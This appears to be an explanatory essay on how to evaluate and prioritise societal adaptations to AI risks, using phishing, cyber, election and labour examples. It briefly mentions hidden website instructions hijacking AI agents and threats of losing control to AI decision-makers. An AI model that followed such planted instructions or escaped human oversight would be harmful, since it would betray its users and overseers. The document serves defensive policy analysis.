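# How to evaluate and prioritise adaptive responses to AI risks

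## What adaptation to AI means and what has to be judged

Societal adaptation to AI means adjusting laws, institutions, infrastructure and everyday habits so that AI does less harm. Examples include a company training staff to recognise fraudulent emails, a hospital installing backup power in case of a cyberattack, and a legislature criminalising certain uses of AI. Such measures change the rest of society without changing what AI systems can do or how many people have them.

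*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides responses to AI risks into two kinds, much as climate policy includes both cutting emissions to slow warming and building flood defences for the warming that still occurs. Capability-modifying interventions change which AI capabilities developers create or who gets access to them. Examples include testing for dangerous abilities, training models to refuse harmful requests, and limiting who can use them. Adaptive interventions reduce the expected harm without changing either the capabilities or who has access. Bernardi and colleagues observed that most efforts to manage the risks of the most capable systems were capability-modifying. They favour using both kinds together, because they expect restrictions to become less effective as advanced systems become cheaper to build.

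The idea has gained support since. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) made societal resilience a fourth area of safety research, alongside risk assessment, safe development and control, arguing that the growing number of incidents shows that prevention alone is not enough. But there is still no settled way to choose among protective measures. Governments and companies have many options and limited money, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found little concrete evidence on how well most of these measures work against AI risks.

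### From a capability to a harm

Bernardi and colleagues begin with a causal chain of five steps. In development, someone builds a system with a certain capability. Diffusion is the spread of that capability to more users. Use here means use that could cause harm, whether or not the user intends harm. The initial harm is the first harmful event, and the impact is the further damage that follows from it, which an analyst might measure in terms of lives, money or national security. A threat model describes one particular path along this chain.

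Capability-modifying interventions act on development and diffusion. A company might leave a dangerous ability out of a model, release the model in stages, or keep it on its own servers and cut off customers who break the rules. Adaptive interventions act on the rest of the chain, and the authors sort them by where they act. Avoidance makes harmful use rarer. Defence prevents or reduces the first harm when harmful use does occur. Remedy limits the damage that follows the first harm.

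In the simplest case these definitions amount to a multiplication, though Bernardi and colleagues do not write one down:

expected impact = *N* × *p* × *L*

*N* is the number of harmful uses, *p* the chance that any one of them causes the initial harm, and *L* the average loss when it does. Avoidance lowers *N*, defence lowers *p* and remedy lowers *L*. Suppose that criminals send 1,000 fraudulent messages, that 2% succeed, and that each success costs £50,000. The expected loss is £1 million. Halving either the number of messages or their success rate saves £500,000. Doing both saves £750,000, not £1 million, because the second measure halves a loss that the first has already cut to £500,000. The value of a measure therefore depends on what else is in place. Changing one factor can also change the others. Criminals who meet better filters may send more messages or target a company with worse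 filters.

### The spear-phishing case

Spear phishing is fraud by a message written for a particular person, usually to obtain a password or access to a computer system. In Bernardi and colleagues' running example, a criminal uses a general-purpose AI model to write such messages automatically and tries to get sensitive files from a company, later specified as an arms manufacturer. Sending the messages is the harmful use. The initial harm occurs if the criminal gets into the files. The impact comes later, when the criminal sells them to a foreign state that copies a weapon or learns to exploit its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

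Avoidance here could mean making staff names and contact details harder to find, or making the threat of punishment credible. Punishment comes after the crime, but the authors class it as avoidance because it mainly serves to deter. For defence, the company can train its employees, install tools that flag suspicious emails, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, each with a colleague's approval. As remedies, the company could keep false documents on its servers so that the buyer cannot trust what it bought, and governments could make it less attractive for staff to work for the foreign state, since a stolen design is often little use without the unwritten knowledge of the people who made it.

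*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language account by one of the paper's authors, gives a second version of the case in which the criminals want money. Here the defences are spam filters and public awareness, and the remedy is insurance or compensation for the victims. The attack is much the same, so the remedies differ entirely because of what the analyst took the impact to be. Compensation can restore someone's savings but not a secret. It also moves part of the loss to an insurer or to taxpayers, so an evaluator who counts only the victim's losses will overrate compensation.

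Bernardi and colleagues accept that one can map real events onto the five steps in several equally valid ways, and they advise fixing one use, harm or impact and working out the other steps from there. The line between adapting to AI and modifying it is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Marking pictures as AI-generated is capability modification when the developer builds the mark into the system, but having cameras and editing software record where a picture came from is defence. Bernardi and colleagues also list investment in making AI systems act as people wish as a defence against loss of control, although by their own definition it looks like a change to the systems. An evaluator therefore learns more by asking which link of the chain a measure weakens, and how, than by classifying it as adaptation or modification.

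### Three threats, and no verdict on the measures

The paper applies the framework to three threats.

| Threat | Harmful use | Initial harm | Avoidance | Defence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election manipulation | People make synthetic media to mislead voters | Voters hold false beliefs about the election | Criminal penalties; identity checks on social media | Awareness campaigns; records of where media came from; detection tools | Open investigations; in extreme cases, a new election |
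| Cyberterrorism | AI helps small groups attack critical infrastructure | Services fail or suffer damage; attackers steal data | International agreements on prosecution; better detection of intruders | AI tools that find and repair software flaws; information-sharing networks | Compensation; backup systems; plans for rapid repair |
| Loss of control to AI decision-makers | Institutions rely more and more on AI, often with no ill intent | AI makes high-stakes decisions without effective human oversight | Mandatory testing before automation | Human approval of decisions; audits; protection for whistleblowers | Removing a harmful AI from its role; shared incident reports |

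Bernardi and colleagues say they make no claim about how likely or important these threats are, or about the merits of any measure they list. They offer the examples as an aid to brainstorming, and add in a footnote that a proper treatment would need "vastly more detail and careful analysis". This leaves a large gap for anyone with a budget, because the paper does not indicate how many intrusions an information-sharing network prevents, or whether a city with money for one measure should spend it on backup systems or on repair drills. The cyber threat has also become more pressing since they described it. Casper and Mindermann report that new AI models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

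### The cycle of adaptation

Someone has to choose among such measures, put them in place and check on them afterwards. Bernardi and colleagues describe this work as a cycle of three steps that society keeps repeating:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Identify possible responses and assess them.
3. Implement the appropriate ones and measure how effective they are.

Measuring what a response achieved shows how much risk is left, and with that the cycle starts again.

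Much of the first step is getting information early. Before a system exists, reports on computing power can indicate where new capabilities will probably appear. Tests before release can reveal dangerous abilities, and after release, usage statistics and incident reports can show what people do with the system. Two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, acted on this sort of foresight when they invested in hardening infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws were widespread. Useful signals can also come from unlikely places, such as a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Casper and Mindermann cite an analysis of its posts which found that talk of emotional dependence rose sharply almost six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem.

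Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to carry out this cycle. Bengio and colleagues define it more broadly, as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, so protective measures also count as part of it. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a community's ability to cope with outside stresses and points to a tension between preserving a system as it was and transforming it. The choice of definition can change how a response is judged. A plan that restores a power grid exactly as it was before an attack succeeds at coping but leaves the grid just as easy to attack again. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) warns that the term could become an "empty buzzword".

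### Four questions about any measure

Section 5.2 of the paper, in the January 2025 version, has only a few sentences of guidance on judging responses. It says evaluators should consider a measure's cost-effectiveness, meaning the harm it averts for the money spent, and its effect on beneficial activity. The methods it lists are modelling, which is theoretical, and controlled trials and natural experiments, which are empirical.

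Anti-phishing training shows how these methods differ. A modeller would estimate the number of attacks, the share that succeed and the loss from each, then calculate how much a given improvement would save. In a controlled trial, a company would train a random half of its staff, send everyone a harmless imitation attack and compare how many in each half fall for it. In a natural experiment, an event or rule, rather than a researcher, determines who is affected, and researchers compare those people with the rest. If a regulator required the training only at banks above a certain size, for example, researchers could compare banks just above the line with banks just below it. Section 5.3 of the paper adds monitoring after adoption, so that those responsible can decide whether to expand, change or drop the measure.

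Section 2.2 argues that adaptation can spare the beneficial uses that restrictions block. The paper has no numbered research agenda, but this argument and the passages above yield four questions to ask of any measure: does it work, what does it cost, what else does it change, and is it better than restricting the capability?

A measure's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. This can be hard to isolate, even when adaptation succeeds. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives road safety as an example of success, noting that road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept rising. Seatbelts, crumple zones, airbags, speed limits, safety campaigns and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped, but we can't tell from the falling total how much each contributed. Pedestrians also became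 more careful on their own. Bernardi and colleagues expect some spontaneous adaptation to AI too, so a new measure should be compared with a society that is already adjusting. A measure may also work as intended yet achieve little because something it depends on has failed. Bengio and colleagues note that after Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because staff could not get to work by road or rail.

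Costs include the time people spend in training or waiting for approval, as well as the purchase price. Who bears these costs also matters. Bengio and colleagues point out that the benefits of resilience are spread across many parties, so each invests too little. A measure can therefore be well worth its cost to a country even when it isn't worth buying for any single company there.

Side effects are the unintended results of a measure, including any beneficial activity it prevents. Section 2.2 of the paper presents them as a drawback of restrictions: removing knowledge of virology from a model might hinder a bioterrorist, but would also hinder students and scientists who want to fight disease. Adaptive measures have side effects too. Laws against election deepfakes can conflict with free speech, as the paper acknowledges, and identity checks on social media would affect dissidents as well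 as automated accounts. Tools that find software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, a problem Bengio and colleagues discuss. Some side effects are welcome, such as a hospital's backup generator also providing power during a storm.

Comparing an adaptive measure with a restriction on AI means answering the other questions for both, from the same starting point. To guard against a biological attack, for instance, developers could filter virology out of AI models, or companies that make DNA to order could screen their orders for dangerous sequences. The filter deprives students of some explanations, and the screening may delay laboratories' work. An evaluator would need to estimate the harm averted and the benefits lost under each option, using the same assumption about how soon an unfiltered model will be available to everybody. Bernardi and colleagues do not list this comparison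 among their criteria, but their case for adaptation depends on its result.

### Why AI is harder to judge than smoking or climate change

Societies have been through similar cycles with other hazards, but Bernardi and colleagues think AI is a harder case because of its pace, the possible scale of its effects and, for some threats, the indirect path from use to damage. They describe AI's causal role as often "indirect, diffuse and unpredictable", far more so than with smoking or climate change, where the mechanisms are simpler and better understood. For example, a voter who sees a fabricated video also reads genuine news, talks to friends who may have seen the same video, and already had political opinions. It is hard to say how much the video influenced the vote, and harder still to say how much of that influence an awareness campaign would have prevented. Researchers also cannot always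 tell whether AI was involved, so Bernardi and colleagues suggest watermarks and other ways of identifying AI content to help with measurement.

AI can also change faster than evaluators can test responses to it. Societies took decades to act on the harm of smoking after it was widely understood. Casper and Mindermann put open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, only 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced systems. A two-year trial could easily produce sound evidence about a form of attack that criminals no longer use. Waiting is also risky if some damage is permanent. Bernardi and colleagues worry that a sudden disruption of the labour market could cause instability much harder to repair than the early effects of automation would have been. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures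 that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

These difficulties are greater for some threats than for others. A company can tell within a day or so whether an employee has fallen for an imitation phishing email, and it can repeat the exercise whenever the attacks change. Election manipulation is harder to assess because the initial harm is a change in what people believe. Gradual loss of control is probably the hardest of the three, because the harm may lie in many decisions that nobody can check any more.

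## Estimating a measure's value with models, indicators and expert judgement

A company facing phishing this year can't wait for a long trial before choosing its protection. It can estimate what each measure would save by multiplying three factors from the causal chain that Bernardi and colleagues describe: the number of harmful uses, the chance that each causes harm, and the loss when it does. All figures in the example below are hypothetical.

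### Two measures against phishing

Criminals send a company 10,000 AI-written phishing messages a year. 3% succeed, and each of the 300 breaches costs $20,000, for a total of $6 million a year. The company is considering two measures, each at $2 million a year. A strict email filter is a defence and would halve the success rate. A system for spotting intruders early and restoring damaged files is a remedy and would halve the loss from each breach. Either would save $3 million, but the filter would also block genuine messages worth $500,000 to the company. An evaluator has to count that side effect as a cost, which makes the remedy the better choice.

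| Package ($ million a year) | Harm that remains | Harm averted | Cost, including blocked mail | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter only | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Recovery system only | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

Each measure is worth buying on its own, but buying both brings no net benefit. Once the recovery system is in place, adding the filter costs $2.5 million and averts only another $1.5 million of harm. A ranked list of single measures would put recovery first and the filter second, without showing that the company should buy only the recovery system. The company needs to compare combinations of measures instead, but the number of combinations grows quickly, reaching 1,024 with ten measures.

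The right package also depends on the size of the threat. If the measures' costs and proportional effects stay the same, the company should buy neither when phishing would cost it less than $4 million a year, only the recovery system between $4 million and $10 million, and both above $10 million. Misestimating the threat by a factor of two can therefore lead to the wrong purchase.

Criminals might also respond to the filter by sending 15,000 messages instead of 10,000, since AI makes the extra ones almost free. Harm would then fall only to $4.5 million, and the filter would no longer pay for itself. The average loss can also be misleading. For example, 299 of the 300 breaches might cost $5,000 each, while the remaining one, in which a weapon design leaks, costs $4.5 million. The total is still about $6 million, but most of a measure's value depends on how it affects that one breach, and backups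 would not help with it.

### What people would do without the measure

The $6 million also assumes that staff will keep falling for the messages at the same rate, which they probably won't. After a few embarrassing breaches, people become suspicious of unexpected requests, and the success rate might drop from 3% to 2%. Harm next year would then be $4 million even without the filter. A filter that halves this harm averts $2 million, less than the $2.5 million it costs. An evaluator who compared this year's $6 million with next year's $2 million would credit the filter with averting $4 million, twice its real effect, and recommend a measure that loses money. Even $2 million may be too high, because the filter might mostly catch clumsy messages that wary staff would have ignored.

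The blog essay *Always Account for Adaptation* argues that forecasters often forget that people adapt to threats. In early March 2020, its writer was stocking up on beans in a Helsinki supermarket, convinced that nobody else had noticed the coronavirus and that society would not respond in time. A week later the bean shelf was empty, and most countries did respond. The essay predicts similar reactions to AI. For instance, if hidden instructions on websites can hijack AI agents, users will restrict their agents to approved sites, and if online fraud gets bad enough, some people will go back to cash. The essay also sees hope in today's poor security habits, since most people could improve them a good deal with little effort once they had a reason to.

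This argument rests on analogy and personal observation, and not everyone finds it convincing. One reader replied to the essay with the example of a streamer who played an entirely AI-generated quiz on air, when only one other viewer seemed to notice or care. The essay also concedes that adaptation could fail if AI capabilities are secret, concentrated in a few hands and very sudden. So the deduction for spontaneous adaptation should probably be large for phishing, which office workers see all the time, and small for a new kind of attack on a power grid.

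The essay also expects much of AI's impact to take the form of adaptation costs instead of direct harm, which can raise a measure's value. Suppose the company's wary staff now spend $1 million worth of time a year phoning colleagues to check that emails are genuine. Phishing then costs the company $5 million a year, counting both breaches and phone calls. If the filter were good enough to make the calls unnecessary, it would save $3 million and be worth buying after all. An evaluator therefore has to subtract the harm that people would have avoided on their own, but add back the time and effort the measure saves them.

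### Measuring preparedness instead of harm

Nobody has good figures to multiply for an AI-assisted attack on a power grid or the deliberate release of a pathogen. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* is a way to assess a country before any such shock has happened. Gandhi and colleagues first name the qualities that should determine how badly a country would suffer, then choose a measurable indicator for each. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that make a society susceptible to harm. Coping capacity is what the society can draw on to respond and recover immediately after a shock. Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce a risk or prepare for it over the medium and long term.

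The prototype has indicators for two groups of risks: cyberattacks, and chemical or biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues tried it on public data about Australia, and the table gives some of their results. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries, and GitHub is a website where programmers share code.

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees reported attacks (OECD average 19.53%); 97.1% of people use the internet | 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people (OECD average 4.6); 3.2 infant deaths per 1,000 births (OECD average 4.0) |
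| Coping capacity | 1.8 million developers on GitHub, as a stand-in for security professionals; a national response centre open day and night | Two of six Queensland hospitals in one survey had run relevant training in the past year |
| Adaptive capacity | 15% of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024 | No rule that companies must screen orders for made-to-order DNA |

These numbers are hard to interpret. Gandhi and colleagues had not defined how much resilience would be enough and had no matching data from other countries, so they could not say whether Australia was well prepared. Many of their sources were international rankings, which only show how countries compare with each other. One health security index ranked Australia second in the world for the responsible conduct of risky biological research, with a score of just 50%. The International Telecommunication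 Union, a United Nations agency, put Australia in its top cybersecurity tier, "role-modelling", in 2024, when 85% of Australian government bodies fell short of the required practices. The results table also includes a grade of B− from Claude, an AI model, in its entry on the national plan for chemical, biological and nuclear incidents.

Gandhi and colleagues sensibly did not combine all this into a score. They concluded only that Australia may have room to improve its medical stockpiles, DNA screening, emergency training, government cybersecurity and supply of security staff.

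A proper baseline would show how far Australia falls short, but not how much closing the gap would help. If the share of government bodies with the required practices rose from 15% to 60%, the number of successful attacks might fall sharply, or hardly at all if attackers mostly exploit weaknesses that those practices don't cover. Some indicators also reflect capacity without contributing to it. For example, a government could double its count of GitHub developers by paying people to open accounts, but this wouldn't make the country safer.

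Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society made no meaningful response. This is close to the quantity an evaluator needs, but they judged it too difficult to put into practice. They also say that choosing better indicators will require evidence about how AI harms arise and what prevents them. A government can therefore use the framework to find neglected areas, but it needs other evidence to choose measures for those areas.

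The same gap appears when researchers apply the framework to companies. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons and colleagues wrote 16 indicators for companies that deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) and looked for evidence of them in 21 public documents from Microsoft. Coverage was strong where resilience suited the company's product strategy, as with security products, and weaker on emergency shutdown, compensation for people harmed by errors, and public reporting of incidents. But the exercise measures what Microsoft discloses, so it can't confirm that the company does what it describes or that it lacks what the documents leave out.

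Expert judgement also affects the score through the choice of indicators. Simons and colleagues built most of their indicators from a list of practices that experts had marked as high priority. The list had little on background vulnerability or on using AI for defence, so they added an indicator for each. A useful practice that neither they nor the experts had thought of would not raise a company's score.

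They suggest that future researchers check whether companies that cover more of the indicators have fewer or less severe incidents. This would be an advance, but the result could mislead. A company that logs its agents' actions carefully will find incidents that a careless one misses, and a company may add safeguards because it has recently had more or worse incidents than usual. Either would make the safeguards look useless or even harmful.

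### Choosing when nobody agrees on the odds

Analysts sometimes cannot agree on how likely different futures are, or even on which model describes them. Decision theorists call this deep uncertainty. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes one response, robust decision making, which looks for robust options rather than a clear optimum. Analysts test each option against many possible futures and prefer one that does tolerably well in most of them. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites an example from outside AI, a British case study that applied the method to state support for nuclear programmes.

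In the phishing example, suppose the analysts agree on what the filter and the recovery system do, but not on whether phishing would otherwise cost the company $2 million, $6 million or $20 million a year. The table gives the net benefit of each package in each of these futures. The last column shows each package's largest regret, which is the most the company could lose by choosing that package instead of the one that turned out to be best.

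| Package ($ million a year) | Harm of 2 | Harm of 6 | Harm of 20 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10.5 |
| Filter only | −1.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Recovery system only | −1 | 1 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Both | −3 | 0 | 10.5 | 3 |

The recovery system is the best choice in only one of the three futures, but it is never more than $2.5 million worse than the best, so a cautious company would choose it. However, the cautious choice can have a lower average benefit. If the $20 million future had a 50% chance and the other two 25% each, buying both measures would bring an average benefit of $4.5 million, compared with $4 million for the recovery system alone.

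A full analysis would vary many assumptions at once over thousands of runs, including how well each measure works, which is often the least certain number. Analysts would then look for the combinations of assumptions under which an option fails. They might find that the recovery system does badly whenever intruders destroy the backups as well, and so recommend keeping one copy offline. This search for failures may be the most useful part of the method, because analysts can use it to improve an option instead of merely comparing it with others.

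The company could also buy the recovery system now and plan to add the filter if breaches exceed 500 a year. At $20,000 each, 500 breaches would cause $10 million in losses without either measure, which is the point where buying both becomes worthwhile. This plan only works if the warning comes early enough to act on. Counting breaches would be enough for phishing, where each breach is fairly small, but a government would need a warning before the first successful attack on its power grid.

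Robust decision making doesn't require agreement on probabilities, but someone still has to decide which futures to include. If the analysts add one in which phishing costs the company $60 million a year, the largest regret from buying only the recovery system rises to $12.5 million, and buying both becomes the robust choice. People can disagree about whether including such an extreme case is prudent or far-fetched, and the calculation can't settle that. Some experts expect catastrophe from AI and others expect very little harm, so much of their disagreement about probabilities is likely to recur as disagreement about which futures to include.

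### What experts would study first

When neither data nor models can settle a question, governments usually ask experts. The Singapore Consensus draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its 2026 edition (Casper, Mindermann et al.) divides the new research area of societal resilience into three branches: monitoring how people use AI, responding to incidents, and building infrastructure for AI agents.

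In light of the past year's events, they single out several topics in this area:

- how AI affects work, education and politics, and what governments and companies can do about it
- ways to identify AI agents, monitor those who supply their computing power and intervene when needed
- how far AI companies have automated their own research, and whether AI systems can safely oversee other AI systems

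For incident response, they list five goals without ranking them: preparing for biological, chemical, cyber and deepfake threats; developing AI that favours defenders; reporting incidents; teaching the public about AI; and helping institutions recover from disruption. They come closest to ranking these goals when they discuss timing. They write that government preparation for AI-enabled terrorism "may be particularly crucial in the coming months", and express similar urgency about the cyber threats that followed Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. They also acknowledge that the contributors do not all agree on how to prioritise the research.

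A research priority is not the same as a measure worth funding, because an important problem may need no more research, or may be one that research can't solve. Casper and Mindermann say that the largest barrier for tools that trace the origin of pictures and videos is getting developers to standardise them and build them into applications. Another study of watermarks may therefore achieve less than an agreement among the main platforms. The report also leaves out policy research, so we can't infer anything about the value of compensation schemes or rules for rerunning an election from their absence.

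Work on job losses has likewise done more to sort measures than to rank them. *Societal Adaptation to AI Human-Labor Automation* (Rymon, 2024), a prizewinning four-week project for an AI governance course, applies Bernardi and colleagues' framework to the threat of mass unemployment. It covers measures such as steering AI towards tasks that complement human workers, taxing automation, reforming education, and replacing both the income and the psychological benefits that people get from work. In the abstract, Rymon sorts these by what they can achieve over time. Changing AI capabilities can slow the transition in the short term, but Rymon considers significant automation inevitable, so long-term adaptation has to come from the measures that help society adjust. The abstract doesn't rank the measures within either group.

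Bengio and colleagues also sort responses to job losses, but by function: monitoring skills to identify occupations at risk, retraining people who lose their jobs, and lifelong learning to help workers adapt. They add that a measure's value depends on the harm and how it comes about, and on the language, location and economic circumstances of the people it is for. A retraining programme that works for bank clerks in Singapore may do little for call-centre workers in Manila. To rank the programme against a tax on automation, an analyst would need to know how many trainees would have found work anyway, how much employment the tax would preserve, and how much output would be lost under each.

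Rymon's abstract recommends settling some decisions in advance through "if-then commitments", which are promises to take a particular step if a stated condition occurs. For example, a government might promise to extend income support when unemployment in an occupation passes a certain level. The company's trigger of 500 breaches works the same way. The company could calculate its trigger because it knew what a breach cost and what the filter would prevent, but nobody yet has the equivalent figures for unemployment.

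## What trials and real-world observation show

Testing the measures would be the best way to get the missing figures, but few people have done so for AI risks. Many measures are still at an early stage, and the examples Bengio and colleagues give come from hazards that did not involve AI.

Bengio and colleagues sort the measures by four functions. Resistance acts before a shock to make it less likely or less severe. Absorption keeps essential services running during the shock, recovery restores normal service afterwards, and adaptation changes the system so that the next shock does less damage. Against cyberattacks, for example, a hospital could require a second proof of identity at login (resistance), isolate infected computers while backup systems keep the wards running (absorption), rebuild its records from offline copies (recovery), and report the incident so that other hospitals can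 learn from it (adaptation). Some measures serve several functions.

Evaluators need a different measure for each function, such as the number of break-ins for resistance or the hours of lost service for absorption. Resistance is usually easier to test than absorption or recovery, since a hospital may go years without an attack that tests its backups.

### Phishing training

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a large trial at UC San Diego Health, a US healthcare organisation. The organisation randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent each employee one imitation phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, either static or interactive, with either general advice or advice about that particular email. In the fifth, anyone who clicked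 saw only an error message.

The trained groups' click rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. After adjusting for differences between emails and for people's earlier clicks, Ho and colleagues estimated that training reduced the odds of a click by 9.5%. Click rates depended far more on which email was sent than on training, as these examples from the trial show.

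| Subject of the email | Untrained group | Four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% clicked | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

A company that trains everybody and only tracks its click rate could therefore overestimate the effect of the training. If it sent the vacation email in January and the login email in June, clicks would fall from about 31% to 1%, and the training would seem very effective.

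One reason for the small effect is that few people took in the training. Only those who clicked saw it, over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed 24% of them. Those who had completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who had not. Among people shown static pages, the odds rose by 18.5% with each additional session they completed. But completion was not randomly assigned, so these differences may partly reflect the kind of person who finishes a training page, or who clicks often enough to see several.

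Training did worse in an earlier trial. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) found in *Phishing in Organizations* that 801 people with training fell for two or more imitation emails, compared with 647 without it. They suggest people may have misread the training page as a sign that the company had protected them from a real attack. Ho and colleagues also describe a later, smaller study by Lain's team in which training helped slightly, but no more than emails warning of consequences for future failures. The benefit of training may come mostly from reminding people that phishing exists.

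The same question is much harder to answer without an untrained group. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied the records of 19,341 university employees over 17 imitation campaigns, in which everyone who clicked saw a training page. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not. Those who received training were already prone to clicking, so this gap alone does not show that training did harm. After adjusting for such differences, Hydari and colleagues estimated that a click followed by training raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Pages that appealed to emotion or explained how to report an email could largely remove this effect. The adjustments depend on statistical assumptions that random assignment would have made unnecessary.

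For the hypothetical company that loses $6 million a year to phishing, a 9.5% cut in successful attacks would save about $570,000. Training would be worth buying if it cost less than that, including staff time, and if breaches fell in proportion to clicks. Training would be worth much less to the arms manufacturer in Bernardi and colleagues' example, because the criminal needs only one person to click. If each recipient has a 10% chance of clicking, a criminal who emails 50 employees has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one click. Cutting the individual rate to 8.3% only lowers that chance to 98.7%. Ho and colleagues suggest spending on technical protection instead, such as physical security keys for logging in. This seems sensible, though they did not test it in their trial.

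The trial also took place in one organisation, and its emails came from a commercial library of templates, not from an AI model writing to each employee individually. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a survey study of AI-written phishing, more personal messages were more convincing and made people more likely to say that they would click. Even people who would not have clicked were less inclined to report the more personal messages. The researchers did not test any training, and people may not act at work as they say they would in a survey. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that training against generic emails would work as well against personal ones. The hospital trial also did not measure whether training led people to report attacks sooner, which matters because quick reports can protect colleagues even after someone has clicked.

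### Finding and fixing software flaws

Defenders can also use AI to repair software before criminals exploit it. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA and ARPA-H, tested this on open-source software. According to *SoK*, a study of the competition by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on software from 24 projects. The organisers had hidden 63 flaws in the software. Most were handmade imitations of past flaws, so that AI models could not simply recall the answers.

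DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them. A patch took 45 minutes on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Part of this improvement came from rule changes. For the final, the organisers no longer required a team to prove that a flaw existed to get credit for patching it, and they gave teams more freedom over their budgets and computers.

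DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task and compared this with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including a proof that a flaw exists or a verdict on someone else's report. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws they patched. A single system might cost less per flaw, since the seven systems often duplicated each other's work. Neither the $152 nor the $6,600 includes the cost of building the systems.

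False alarms are the main side effect, because the volunteers who maintain open-source software have to check every report. The scoring penalised them only mildly: a team whose submissions were wrong half the time lost just 6% of its points on that task. The competition also compared the systems only with each other, so it does not show how many flaws human experts would have found in the same code for the same money. Finding a flaw prevents an attack only if someone installs the patch in time. Bengio and colleagues cite a case closer to measuring protection, in which Google's Big Sleep system reportedly helped to stop attackers from exploiting a particular flaw in 2025, but a single case does not show how often this happens.

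AI can now prove that a program lacks certain kinds of flaw. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the AI model Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Ordinary testing runs a program on many inputs and looks for crashes, so it can miss an input that causes a failure, whereas a proof covers every input within stated limits. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

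This is good evidence that a powerful defence has become much cheaper, but weak evidence of how many attacks it will prevent. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs apply to 239 specified ways into the software, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a model of one type of computer. An attacker can look for a way in that the proofs don't cover, or persuade an employee to hand over a password. To measure the protection, researchers could offer proofs to a random half of a large set of similar libraries and count later break-ins through each half. They would also need to check whether attackers had merely moved from one half to the other.

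### Warnings and labels before elections

Awareness campaigns, AI labels and corrections aim to change what people believe, so an evaluator has to check whether they also make people doubt things that are true.

Suppose that an awareness campaign reduces the share of voters who believe a typical fabricated video from 40% to 30%, but also reduces the share who believe a typical genuine one from 80% to 70%. A voter who sees 10 fabricated videos and 90 genuine ones will, on average, believe one fewer fabrication but reject nine more genuine videos, so their total mistakes rise from 22 to 30. A trial that showed people only fabricated videos would make this campaign look like a success. The campaign could still be worthwhile if believing a fabrication did far more harm than doubting a genuine video, but evaluators would have to measure both kinds of mistake to find out.

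The effect of labels also depends on whether campaigns use them. If a label cuts belief in a fabricated video from 40% to 20%, but only 30% of fabricated videos carry one, average belief falls only to 34%. An experiment in which everyone sees the label would measure the 20-point effect but not compliance, so a count of unlabelled videos is also needed. If compliance is the problem, enforcement will help more than a better-designed label. Viewers might also treat a missing label as a sign that a video is genuine. If this raised belief in unlabelled fabrications from 40% to about 49%, it would cancel the benefit.

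Even a careful experiment of this kind would measure beliefs about particular videos, usually soon after people had watched them. It couldn't show whether labelling changed an election result. Campaigns might also respond to labels by using genuine footage in misleading ways, which AI labels wouldn't flag.

### Human checks on AI decisions

A common protection against bad AI decisions is to have a person approve each decision, but this works only if the person notices the mistakes. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) describes an experiment in which doctors read chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong. Wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate, whether they thought it came from an AI system or from a human expert. Telling people that advice comes from AI may therefore do little to protect them.

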